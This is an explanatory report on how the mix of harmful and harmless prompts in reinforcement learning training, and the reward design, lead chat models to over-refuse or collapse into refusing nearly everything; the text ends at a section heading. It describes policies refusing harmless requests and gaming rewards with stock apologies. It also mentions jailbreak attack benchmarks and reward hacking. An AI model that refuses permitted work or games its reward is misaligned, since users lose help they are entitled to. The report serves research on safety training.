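# The share of harmful prompts in reinforcement learning prompt sets, and refusal collapse

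## What is a reinforcement learning prompt set, and what counts as refusal collapse?

A chat assistant begins as a language model that has learned to continue text. Developers then train it further, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model questions with answers and train it to reproduce the answers. In reinforcement learning, they give it only questions, score the answers it produces, and adjust it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much safety training happens in this second stage, where developers include requests the model should refuse and reward it for producing nothing harmful. The model can also learn to refuse harmless requests, in bad cases nearly all of them. How often it does so depends partly on the mix of harmful and harmless questions and partly on how developers score the answers.

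### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. The prompt set is the collection of prompts from which training samples. At each step, the training program draws some prompts from the set and samples one or more responses to each, called rollouts, from the policy. A scoring function gives every rollout a number, the reward. An update rule then raises the probability of rollouts that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. The two common update rules, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

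A reinforcement learning prompt set can be small. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 prompts. They went through the set three times, sampling eight rollouts per prompt each time, which makes about 48,000 scored responses.

A reinforcement learning prompt set contains questions without answers. In the same experiment, Kim and colleagues first ran a supervised stage, for which they paired 1,000 harmful prompts with reasoning and answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, four per prompt. For the reinforcement learning stage they collected only prompts. A harmful prompt in a reinforcement learning set therefore comes with no instruction to refuse. The policy tries different responses, and the reward alone determines which ones training strengthens. Asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, a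 policy might apologise, return an empty response, or remark that cocktails are sweet. All three replies are harmless, so a reward that checks only for harm would score them equally.

### Kinds of prompt and kinds of reward

A harmful prompt is a request that the model should not fulfil under the developer's rules, such as one in Kim and colleagues' set for a plan to steal intellectual property and sell it on the black market. An ordinary harmless prompt is an everyday request that does not resemble a harmful one, such as a question in the same set about which souvenirs to look for in local markets. A borderline prompt is harmless but looks harmful. The usual example is "How can I kill a Python process?", where "kill" means to stop a running program. Kim and colleagues call such prompts "ambiguous", and their set includes a request for a tutorial on setting up a clearly fictional parody account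 of a public figure.

Each developer decides where to draw the line between harmful and borderline prompts. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at OpenAI that used a sample content policy, which assigned a desired type of response to each category of request. Under this policy, a request for malware gets a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A message from someone who wants to end their life gets a soft refusal, which offers sympathy but no methods. A request to classify hateful text gets an answer.

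Kim and colleagues score harmful and harmless prompts differently. On a harmful prompt the rollout earns a safety reward. A moderation tool rates the answer from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of harm, $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and the reward is

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max(s_i) < 0.1 \\ 1 - \max(s_i) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On a harmful prompt, a curt refusal earns the full reward. On a harmless prompt, whether ordinary or borderline, the response is rewarded for helpfulness. A reward model, trained on preference data to score responses, rates the answer, and a squashing function maps the rating to between 0 and 1. A refusal should score badly on these prompts. Mu and colleagues instead add a rule-based term to the score of a reward model that scores only helpfulness, and the rules in that term depend on whether the prompt calls for a refusal or an answer.

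Both designs need a label on every prompt, because the label determines how the response is scored, and labels can be wrong. Mu and colleagues had people label their safety prompts and also ran an automatic labeller on them. The human labels agreed on 85% of the prompts that the automatic labeller marked for an answer, 90% of those it marked for a hard refusal, and 96% of those it marked for a soft refusal. A mislabelled borderline prompt is worse than a missing one, because training then rewards the policy for refusing a question it should answer.

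### Two meanings of "share"

Papers that report a share of harmful prompts may be measuring different quantities. The whole-set share is the number of harmful prompts divided by the number of all prompts in the set. The refuse-to-answer ratio compares the number of prompts to refuse with the number to answer, counting only the safety prompts.

Suppose a developer trains on 20,000 prompts. Of these, 18,000 are requests unrelated to safety, such as code, essays and mathematics. The other 2,000 are safety prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful and 1,000 are borderline prompts that the model should answer. The model should refuse the harmful prompts, which make up 50% of the safety prompts and 5% of the whole set. One paper might therefore report "50% harmful" and another "5% harmful" for the same mix of prompts.

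The two quantities can also change independently. If the developer doubles the safety part to 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and keeps the total at 20,000, the whole-set share rises to 10% while the split stays at 50%. If the safety part instead stays at 2,000 prompts but 1,600 are harmful, the split rises to 80% and the whole-set share to only 8%.

Kim and colleagues use the whole-set share, which they write as λ. At λ = 0.3, their 2,000 prompts consist of 600 harmful, 700 ordinary harmless and 700 borderline ones. They train on nothing else in that stage, so harmful prompts make up a far larger share of the training prompts than they would in a general-purpose run. Mu and colleagues vary both quantities in separate experiments: the number of safety prompts the policy sees during PPO, and the ratio of hard refusals to prompts it should answer. By the human labels, their training prompts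 included 2,679 for hard refusal, 2,679 to answer and 513 for soft refusal, so the default ratio was one to one. These prompts were used alongside a separate set of prompts about helpfulness alone, so 50% is not the whole-set share. The paper's 1% figure is the human safety data as a fraction of the comparisons that trained the reward model, and it does not include prompts for the policy.

### Over-refusal and refusal collapse

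Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) define it in *OR-Bench* as a model's failure to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible, and they say the developers of leading models use the same definition. In one of their borderline cases, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Refusal can also be partial. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that some models called killing time at the airport unsafe and then listed pleasant ways to pass the time there. It counted such replies separately from full refusals. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts in *XSTest* and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. By the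 time of OR-Bench, the larger Llama 3 model answered nearly all of the same prompts properly.

Refusal collapse is the extreme of over-refusal, in which the policy refuses nearly everything or gives empty or stock replies whatever the question. Kim and colleagues produced this by training on harmful prompts alone. Asked "How do I shoot a goal in football?", the model reasoned that instructions might encourage injury, and ended by wishing the user well with a fun and valuable sport. In a more severe run, where some of the examples in the supervised stage had contained no reasoning, the model also skipped the reasoning and said only that it could not assist. When Mu and colleagues first trained on human safety data, their model similarly refused every evaluation prompt that it should have answered.

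For the mixture of prompts, the concern is whether refusals spread to requests that deserve an answer, but several papers use "collapse" for something else, sometimes the opposite. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety collapse" for reasoning models answering harmful requests, and "Onset Refusal Collapse" for a sudden drop, at the first generated token, in the internal signal that goes with refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise applies "safety collapse" to aligned models that begin to comply with harmful requests after further training on innocent data, sometimes after as few as 100 examples. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) connects refusal collapse with the narrowing of refusals to a small set of near-identical sentences. A model can do that on harmful prompts while still answering harmless ones well, in which case the stock wording is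 a matter of style.

### How researchers measure each side

Measuring over-refusal requires harmless prompts that a badly trained model might refuse. Ordinary prompts work poorly because, as Cui and colleagues point out, a random sample from standard datasets yields very few refusals. Röttger and colleagues therefore wrote theirs by hand. Their test, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts in ten groups of 25, which cover words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and privacy questions about fictional characters, among others. It also has 200 harmful prompts, most of them made by slightly editing a harmless one, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The over-refusal score is the percentage of the 250 harmless prompts that a model refuses.

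OR-Bench tests at scale whether models refuse harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted model, Mixtral, write harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrite each as five harmless ones that still looked suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 of these prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, plus 600 harmful prompts as a check. Cui and colleagues estimate that a prompt that passed the vote has about a 1.8% chance of being harmful, so a model that refused none of the 80,000 would probably be answering some requests that it should refuse.

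Neither benchmark alone can distinguish heavy over-refusal from collapse, because both consist of suspicious-looking prompts. Telling them apart also requires ordinary requests. In one comparison, Kim and colleagues added 500 random non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A model that refuses many of these has a much more serious problem than one that refuses questions about killing Python processes.

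Responses to harmful prompts are usually measured by the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that get the model to do the harmful thing. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, and a classifier decides whether the model's reply carries out the behaviour. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues fixed reply length at 512 tokens after finding that it alone could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. Kim and colleagues report the converse, a defence success rate, averaged over four attacks. Cui and colleagues describe WildJailbreak's attacks as derived from strategies that users employ. Yang and colleagues test on WildJailbreak, but Kim and colleagues take harmful training prompts from it, so a good WildJailbreak score means less for a model trained on prompts from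 the same collection.

### Why one number is not enough

A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless", and Mu and colleagues' over-cautious first run got a "perfect" safety score. Less extreme over-refusal is easier to miss. Yang and colleagues tested SafePath, a method based on having the model begin its reasoning with a phrase about safety, on a version of Llama 8B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. Judged by WildJailbreak alone, SafePath was the best method they tried on that model, cutting attack success from 50.8% to 0.8%. But it also raised the over-refusal score on XSTest from 5.2 to 74.8, the worst of the methods tested.

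The opposite mistake is also possible. The first Mistral 7B chat model fully refused only two of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but it also complied with more of the harmful prompts than any other model tested. A model can also have both failures at once. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with plain GRPO had a safety error of 16.12% and an over-refusal rate of 25.60%. The paper's proposed method reduced these to 6.27% and 0.40%.

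Studies disagree about how closely over-refusal is linked to safety across models. Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. Part of the gap comes from how they define safety. Cui and colleagues count a model as safe when it rejects the harmful prompt, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas count it as safe when the reply contains nothing harmful, so a careful answer also passes. Many of the 21 models also had almost no harmful compliance, which leaves little variation to correlate with over-refusal. Comparisons across finished models, each with its own training, are weak evidence about what happens to one model as its prompt mix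 changes. The audit does show that frequent refusal doesn't guarantee safe replies, since Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful replies to 11.70% of the toxic ones.

Some researchers combine safety and over-refusal into one score. Mu and colleagues use the F1 score, the harmonic mean $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the percentage of replies with no disallowed content and $b$ is the percentage of answerable prompts that the model did not refuse. By design, a model that refuses everything has $b = 0$ and scores zero. But the combined score can also mislead. In their human evaluation, a model trained without safety data scored 95.8, ahead of the 91.7 for a model trained on human safety data, which gave no harmful replies but refused about 15% of answerable prompts. The first model scored well largely because 283 of the 353 evaluation prompts were harmless,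 and few of those could have drawn a harmful reply from any model. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, only 69.34% of its replies were free of disallowed content.

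## Why can refusing everything earn a high reward?

As the Molotov cocktail example showed, a reward that checks only for harm gives the full reward to an apology, a blank answer or an irrelevant remark. Kim and colleagues gave the full reward to any harm score below 0.1 so that the policy had more freedom to explore. But the threshold also gives a wide range of answers the same reward. If someone asks how to steal wallets, a reply that explains the legal consequences and suggests where to get help with money can earn at most 1, the same as "I'm sorry".

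The reasoning before the answer has little effect on the score, because the moderation tool checks only the final answer. A format reward multiplies the safety reward by 1 if the response contains the markers that open and close the reasoning in the right order, and by 0 otherwise. It doesn't require any text between the markers, so a policy can skip the reasoning, apologise and still earn the maximum reward.

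Mathematics has no equivalent shortcut. Kim and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer and only a few ways to reach it, while a harmful request has many harmless replies that all score highly. They worried that a policy might learn one cautious refusal for everything suspicious more easily than a reply suited to each prompt.

A careful answer can earn 1, just as a refusal can, so a flat reward doesn't by itself explain why the policy would drift towards refusals. Part of the explanation is that careful answers are riskier. Suppose a careful answer stays below the threshold nine times in ten, but goes far enough over it on the tenth to earn only 0.2. Its average reward is 0.92, while a refusal earns 1 every time. This small gap favours refusing on nearly every harmful prompt, and the policy can use the same one-sentence apology for all of them.

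Newer safety rewards often also give refusals a high score. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial classifier, Jev, to estimate the probability that a response meaningfully helps to cause harm. On harmful prompts the reward was one minus that probability, so a refusal earned close to 1. OpenAI's *safe-completion* training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), is an exception. It scores responses to safety-related prompts for both safety and helpfulness, and gives a low reward to safe but unhelpful answers.

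### An early account from Anthropic

Researchers at Anthropic encountered this problem while training some of the first chat assistants with reinforcement learning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to talk to a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers trained a reward model on both kinds of choice, then trained policies to score highly on it.

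Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. A policy can probably score very well on red-teaming prompts, they wrote, by replying with something like "I can't answer that." This requires the policy only to recognise harmful requests, which they expected to be easier than learning to be helpful.

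They offered this as an intuition and did not test it separately, but one of their measurements supports it. While training a 52-billion-parameter policy, they tracked its scores on held-out helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The harmlessness score rose to the upper tail of the reward model's scores for the human comparison data, while the helpfulness score stayed well within the usual range. The policy had almost exhausted the reward available for harmlessness and still had plenty to gain on helpfulness.

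Bai and colleagues also blamed the way they had collected the data. Red-teamers picked the more harmful reply, so each conversation continued from the worse of the two. After the first turn, the data showed what a model should not do but gave little guidance on what an excellent reply to a harmful request would be. The researchers had hoped the model would act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. Anthropic added in a later summary of its *Constitutional AI* research that crowdworkers often rewarded evasive answers to unethical requests. The paper describes the earlier assistant as often refusing controversial questions and sometimes getting stuck in evasive replies after one objectionable query.

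In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts, which they said partly resolved the problem, but they did not report the fraction. Three years later, Kim and colleagues systematically varied the share of harmful prompts and found that refusals rose with it. It is not obvious why the share should matter. If answering harmless prompts earns more reward than refusing them, the policy has no incentive to refuse them, however many harmful prompts are in the set.

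### When refusing pays

The following derivation is original to this report. It compares the average rewards for refusing and for answering, and it ignores most details of training.

Suppose first that the policy can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly. It then earns the most reward by refusing the harmful prompts and answering the rest, whether harmful prompts make up 1% or 99% of the set.

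The share matters for prompts that the policy cannot tell apart. Consider a cluster of prompts that all look alike to the policy, so that it must refuse them all with the same probability $p$. Let $q$ be the fraction of the cluster that is harmful. On a harmful prompt, refusing earns $s$ more than complying. On a harmless prompt, refusing earns $d$ less than answering. Compared with always answering, the policy's average gain per prompt is

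$$p\,\big[\,q s - (1-q)\,d\,\big].$$

Refusing therefore pays when $qs > (1-q)d$, which is the same as

$$q > \frac{d}{s+d}.$$

If refusing a harmful prompt gains 1 and refusing a harmless one loses 0.7, the threshold share of harmful prompts is 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. If refusing a harmless prompt loses only 0.1, the threshold falls to about 9%, because the gain from one harmful prompt then offsets the losses from ten harmless ones.

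The gain is proportional to $p$, so the best policy either refuses the whole cluster or answers all of it. A small change in the mix can therefore switch the best policy from answering the whole cluster to refusing it.

### From the share to the cluster

A developer chooses the share of harmful prompts in the whole set, which differs from the fraction in any one cluster. Call the share $h$. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of all harmful prompts and a fraction $b$ of all harmless prompts fall in the cluster. The harmful part of the cluster is then proportional to $ha$ and the harmless part to $(1-h)b$, so refusing pays when

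$$h > \frac{b\,d}{a\,s + b\,d}.$$

If 20% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones fall in the cluster, with $s = 1$ and $d = 0.7$ as before, the threshold for the whole set is 0.035/0.235, or about 15%.

| Share of harmful prompts in the set | Harmful prompts in the cluster | Harmless prompts in the cluster | Harmful fraction of the cluster | Reward gained by refusing the cluster | Reward lost by refusing the cluster |
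|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 450 | 31% | 200 | 315 |
| 15% | 300 | 425 | 41% | 300 | 297.5 |
| 20% | 400 | 400 | 50% | 400 | 280 |

When 10% of the prompts are harmful, the best policy answers the prompts in the cluster, and so complies with a fifth of the harmful prompts. When 20% are harmful, it refuses the prompts in the cluster, and so refuses one in twenty harmless prompts. This is over-refusal, but far from refusal collapse.

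Collapse requires refusal to become the best response to clusters of ordinary prompts as well, which happens at a higher share of harmful prompts. The threshold depends on how much more common a cluster is among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. The cluster in the example is four times as common among harmful prompts, and its threshold is 15%. For a cluster equally common among both, the threshold is 41%, and for one ten times as common among harmless prompts, it is about 88%. As the share rises, the best policy therefore refuses the most suspicious-looking harmless prompts long before everyday ones. When every prompt is harmful, refusing everything loses no reward, so training does not discourage the policy from refusing questions about football.

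A low share of harmful prompts in the whole set can be misleading for the same reason. In the earlier example of 20,000 prompts, only 5% were harmful. But if the policy can't distinguish 200 of those from 200 of the borderline prompts, that cluster is half harmful, and the policy gains reward by refusing all of it. The 18,000 requests unrelated to safety don't affect this, as long as none of them fall in the cluster.

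Labelling errors lower the share of harmful prompts at which refusal becomes the best policy. If 10% of the harmless prompts in the original cluster are mislabelled as harmful, the policy earns a reward for refusing them, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 12%. Errors of this size are plausible, given how often Mu and colleagues' human and automatic labels disagreed.

### How large are s and d in practice?

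The threshold depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $s$, which developers often set unintentionally. Kim and colleagues pass their helpfulness score through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the reward model gives a good answer a raw score of 2 and a refusal −2, the rewards are 0.88 and 0.12, so $d$ is 0.76. If the raw scores are 0.4 and 0, the rewards are 0.60 and 0.50, so $d$ is only 0.1. A reward model that scores refusals too highly can therefore make refusing worthwhile even when harmful prompts are scarce.

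The loss $d$ can also be nearly the whole reward for a good answer. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes safety training on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, with a different reward model for the harmless ones. Over-refusal earned a reward near zero in that training.

In one version of the reward that Lee and colleagues used, a response to a harmless prompt earned one minus the probability that it declined or deflected the request. A clear refusal therefore earned about 0 and an answer about 1. These values were reversed for harmful prompts, so $s$ and $d$ were both close to 1 and the threshold was about 50%. In another version, a response to a harmless prompt earned a helpfulness score, from 0 to 1, minus the refusal probability. A refusal could then earn as little as −1 and an excellent answer as much as 1, which raised $d$ to about 2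 and the threshold to about 67%.

The difference could matter for their own prompts, of which 40% were harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general instructions. If a policy could not tell the harmful prompts from the borderline ones at all, 40/70, or 57%, of that combined group would be harmful. Refusing the whole group would score higher than complying under the first reward but not under the second. Real policies can tell many of these prompts apart, so this is the worst case.

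Some rewards favour refusal whatever the share of harmful prompts. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it, and 1.5 points for answering a benign question and −1.5 for refusing it. These values give $s = 6$ and $d = 3$, for a threshold of 33%. On ambiguous questions, however, refusing earned 2 points and answering earned 0.5, so refusing them scored higher at any share.

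The results were consistent with this. Yao and colleagues used a large model as a judge to estimate how often the trained models exploited the reward. For their smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the rate was 42.6% with clear-cut data and 48.1% with ambiguous data. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 33.2% to 39.3%. Refusals also became more frequent. The exploitation rates include other kinds of exploitation, such as inventing details about the image, so they don't measure over-refusal alone.

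### Do policies really confuse the two kinds of prompt?

The argument requires that the policy can't fully separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and there is reasonable evidence that it can't. *RISA* (2026), which describes a method for calibrating when a model refuses, tested different refusal thresholds. Raising the threshold slightly reduced over-refusal but could weaken protection against harmful prompts. If the model fully separated the two kinds of prompt, some threshold would have avoided this trade-off.

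An older experiment by Bai and colleagues tested how much harmful and ordinary requests overlap inside the model. They tried to detect red-teaming conversations by measuring how far the model's internal activations lay from those produced by ordinary requests. They scored the detector by the area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. The best score was about 0.85 without any harmful examples to learn from, and about 0.94 with ten. Larger models separated the two kinds of request better.

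Model size also mattered when Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness data from 1 to 10 in training their reward models. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and by only 1.5% for the largest. They suggested that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. They tested reward models, not policies, but the result is what we would expect from the cluster argument, since a model with less overlap should be less sensitive to the mix of data.

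### What the calculation leaves out

The derivation assumes the policy can choose its behaviour in each cluster independently, but the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts. An update that makes refusals more likely on harmful prompts can also make them more likely on harmless prompts outside the cluster, including some that the policy would eventually learn to distinguish from harmful ones. Updates from harmless prompts have the opposite effect. So over-refusal can appear below the calculated threshold, and a large number of ordinary prompts may reduce it somewhat even if none of them are in the cluster.

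The clusters also change during training. Kim and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of attack prompts and of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in a two-dimensional projection. The gap between the two groups was widest in the model trained by reinforcement learning with reasoning, and narrower in models trained without reasoning or by supervised methods. Such projections can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive. If training does improve the separation, the fractions $a$ and $b$ at the start of training overstate the eventual problem.

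The threshold describes the best policy, but training may stop well before reaching it. Each of Lee and colleagues' runs used 32 prompts per step for 300 steps, or 9,600 draws from a set of 12,000 prompts, so no run covered the whole set. Training can also stall, because GRPO learns from differences in reward among responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* notes that this signal vanishes when all the responses earn the same reward. If a model learns to refuse faster than it learns to make fine distinctions, a partly trained policy may refuse much more than the best one would.

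The KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, softens the jump from answering to refusing. Let $\Delta = qs - (1-q)d$ be the average gain from refusing, $\beta$ the weight on the penalty, and $p_0$ the probability that the reference model refuses. In the textbook form of the penalty, the best refusal probability satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

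The softening is slight at the weight of 0.001 that all three of these teams used. Suppose that the reference model refuses 1% of the cluster, with $s = 1$ and $d = 0.7$. Raising the harmful fraction from 41.2% to 41.8% then brings $\Delta$ to 0.01, which is enough to put the best refusal probability above 99%. Bai and colleagues thought their penalty had very little effect and might be unnecessary. A larger weight would make the change more gradual and keep the policy closer to the reference model's behaviour.

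Finally, the derivation allows the policy only to refuse or to comply fully, and a careful partial answer may earn more than either. Suppose this answer earns 0.95 on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a harmless one, while a refusal earns 1 and 0.1, and full compliance earns 0 and 0.8. In a cluster that is 41% harmful, refusing and complying each earn about 0.47 on average, and the careful answer earns about 0.68. But the reward can reinforce such answers only if the policy produces them during training. On plainly harmful prompts, the careful answer still earns less than a refusal, so training on those prompts shifts the policy from careful answers to refusals.

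## How do PPO and GRPO turn a prompt mix into behaviour?

Training moves in small steps towards the policy calculated above, which earns the most reward for a given prompt mix. The update rule determines how much each prompt contributes to a step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) differ in how they compute the advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout scored than expected. Under PPO, but not GRPO, a developer can therefore correct an unbalanced prompt mix by changing the size of the rewards.

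### The two update rules

Both rules sample rollouts from the current policy, adjust the policy, and compare the adjusted version with the one that produced the rollouts. For token $t$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $q$, the comparison is a ratio of probabilities:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}.$$

Both rules then try to increase the average over tokens of

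$$\ell_t = \min\big(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, often 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the token more likely, but gains nothing further once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$. If the advantage is negative, the update makes the token less likely, down to a ratio of $1-\varepsilon$. This clipping stops a single rollout from moving the policy very far in one step.

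PPO gets its advantage from a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward that the policy will earn on a prompt. In the simplest form, with $R$ for the reward and $V(q)$ for the prediction,

$$A = R - V(q).$$

Fuller versions make a prediction at every token and smooth the results. The value model learns from the rewards that rollouts receive, so its prediction follows the policy's recent average reward.

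GRPO has no value model. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, often eight, and compares them with one another. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GRPO averages $\ell_t$ over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group.

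Suppose a policy answers a harmless question in four of eight rollouts and refuses in the rest, and the reward is 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal. With a value estimate of 0.5, PPO gives each answer an advantage of 0.5 and each refusal −0.5, while GRPO gives them 1 and −1.

### The share as a weight

Training draws prompts at random, so the average update is a weighted sum. If $h$ is the share of harmful prompts in the whole set, and $g_H$ and $g_B$ are the average gradients from harmful and harmless prompts, the total is

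$$g = h\,g_H + (1-h)\,g_B.$$

Raising the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 30% triples their weight and cuts the weight on harmless prompts by about a fifth. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in supervised training, multiplying the loss on harmful prompts by λ and the loss on harmless ones by 1 − λ, where λ is the share of harmful prompts before filtering.

A developer can also keep the share of harmful prompts, $h$, fixed and multiply the loss on those prompts by a weight $w$. On average, this pushes the policy in the same direction as a share of $wh/(wh + 1 - h)$. With 20% harmful prompts and a weight of 4, harmful prompts count as much in total as all the others. Weighting needs no extra rollouts, but it magnifies the noise from the harmful prompts already in the set and adds no new kinds of harmful request.

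### Scaling a reward

In PPO, the scale of a reward also affects how much weight its prompts get in training. If a developer multiplies the safety reward by ten and leaves the helpfulness reward alone, the advantages on harmful prompts become about ten times as large once the value model has adjusted to the new scale. Harmful prompts that make up 10% of the set then have about as much weight as they would have had at 53% under the original rewards. Clipping weakens the effect somewhat. Many implementations also rescale all the advantages in a batch together, but this doesn't change the ten-to-one ratio between the two kinds of prompt.

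In GRPO, multiplying every reward for a prompt by ten also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the factor cancels and the advantages stay the same. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect either. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved a related result. The squared advantages in a group add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{G\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\epsilon)^2},$$

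which is almost exactly $G$ whenever the rewards differ at all. Rewards that range from 0.50 to 0.52 therefore produce advantages as large overall as rewards that range from 0 to 1. To balance harmful prompts against harmless ones in GRPO, a developer has to change the share or add an explicit loss weight. Scale still matters within a single prompt's reward. If that reward adds a safety score to a quality score, the larger of the two has more influence on which rollouts rank highest.

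This changes the thresholds worked out earlier from $s$, the reward gained by refusing a harmful prompt, and $d$, the reward lost by refusing a harmless one. PPO approximately follows those thresholds, which describe the reward itself, but GRPO does not, as a short derivation from its formula shows. Suppose the policy cannot tell a cluster of prompts apart, and $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group refuse. If the prompt is harmful and the reward has only two values, each refusal gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each compliant response gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. If the prompt is harmless, the signs are reversed. One harmful prompt therefore pushes towards refusal exactly as hard as one harmless prompt pushes away from it, whatever $s$ and $d$ are.

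GRPO therefore pushes the policy to refuse the whole cluster when more than half of its prompts are harmful. In the earlier example, where the cluster contained 20% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, refusing gave more reward once harmful prompts exceeded 15% of the prompt set, but GRPO would start to favour refusal only at 20%. By the same logic, GRPO would weight correct refusals and correct answers equally under Yao and colleagues' scheme, even though the scheme gives correct refusals twice the reward.

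The 50% figure assumes that every answer earns the same reward. Helpfulness scores usually vary, which weakens the push against refusing. Suppose four refusals of a harmless prompt each earn 0.1 and four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The refusals get an advantage of about −0.75 instead of −1, and the answers average about 0.75. The weakest answer gets −0.45, so training discourages it too. If every harmless prompt in the cluster behaved like this and the safety reward had only two values, training would start to favour refusal when about 43% of the cluster was harmful. A noisy helpfulness score can therefore increase over-refusal even if its average is right.

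### When a group carries no signal

As noted earlier, a uniform group, in which every rollout earns the same reward, gives GRPO no reward signal, because every advantage is zero. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* includes a theorem about how often this happens. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a safe response to a particular prompt. The $G$ rollouts are independent, so they are all safe with probability $p^G$ and all unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one response of each kind, is therefore

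$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The same formula applies to harmless prompts if $p$ is the probability of an answer rather than a refusal.

| Probability of the usual response | Mixed groups, $G=4$ | Mixed groups, $G=8$ | Mixed groups, $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

When the policy responds to a prompt the same way almost every time, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts is mixed is roughly $G$ times the chance of the rare response. Doubling $G$ then nearly doubles the number of useful groups, but also doubles the number of rollouts per prompt.

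Uniform groups are common in other kinds of training too. He et al. trained models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and found that 28–45% of training batches gave no signal. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that when models were trained to operate phone apps, advantages gathered near zero as training went on, most strongly in groups whose average reward was close to the maximum. A developer can track the proportion of uniform groups as an early warning.

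For safety training, the theorem means that a prompt stops contributing to updates once the policy handles it consistently, whether well or badly. A harmful prompt therefore produces no update if the policy always refuses it or always answers it.

### The effective share drifts

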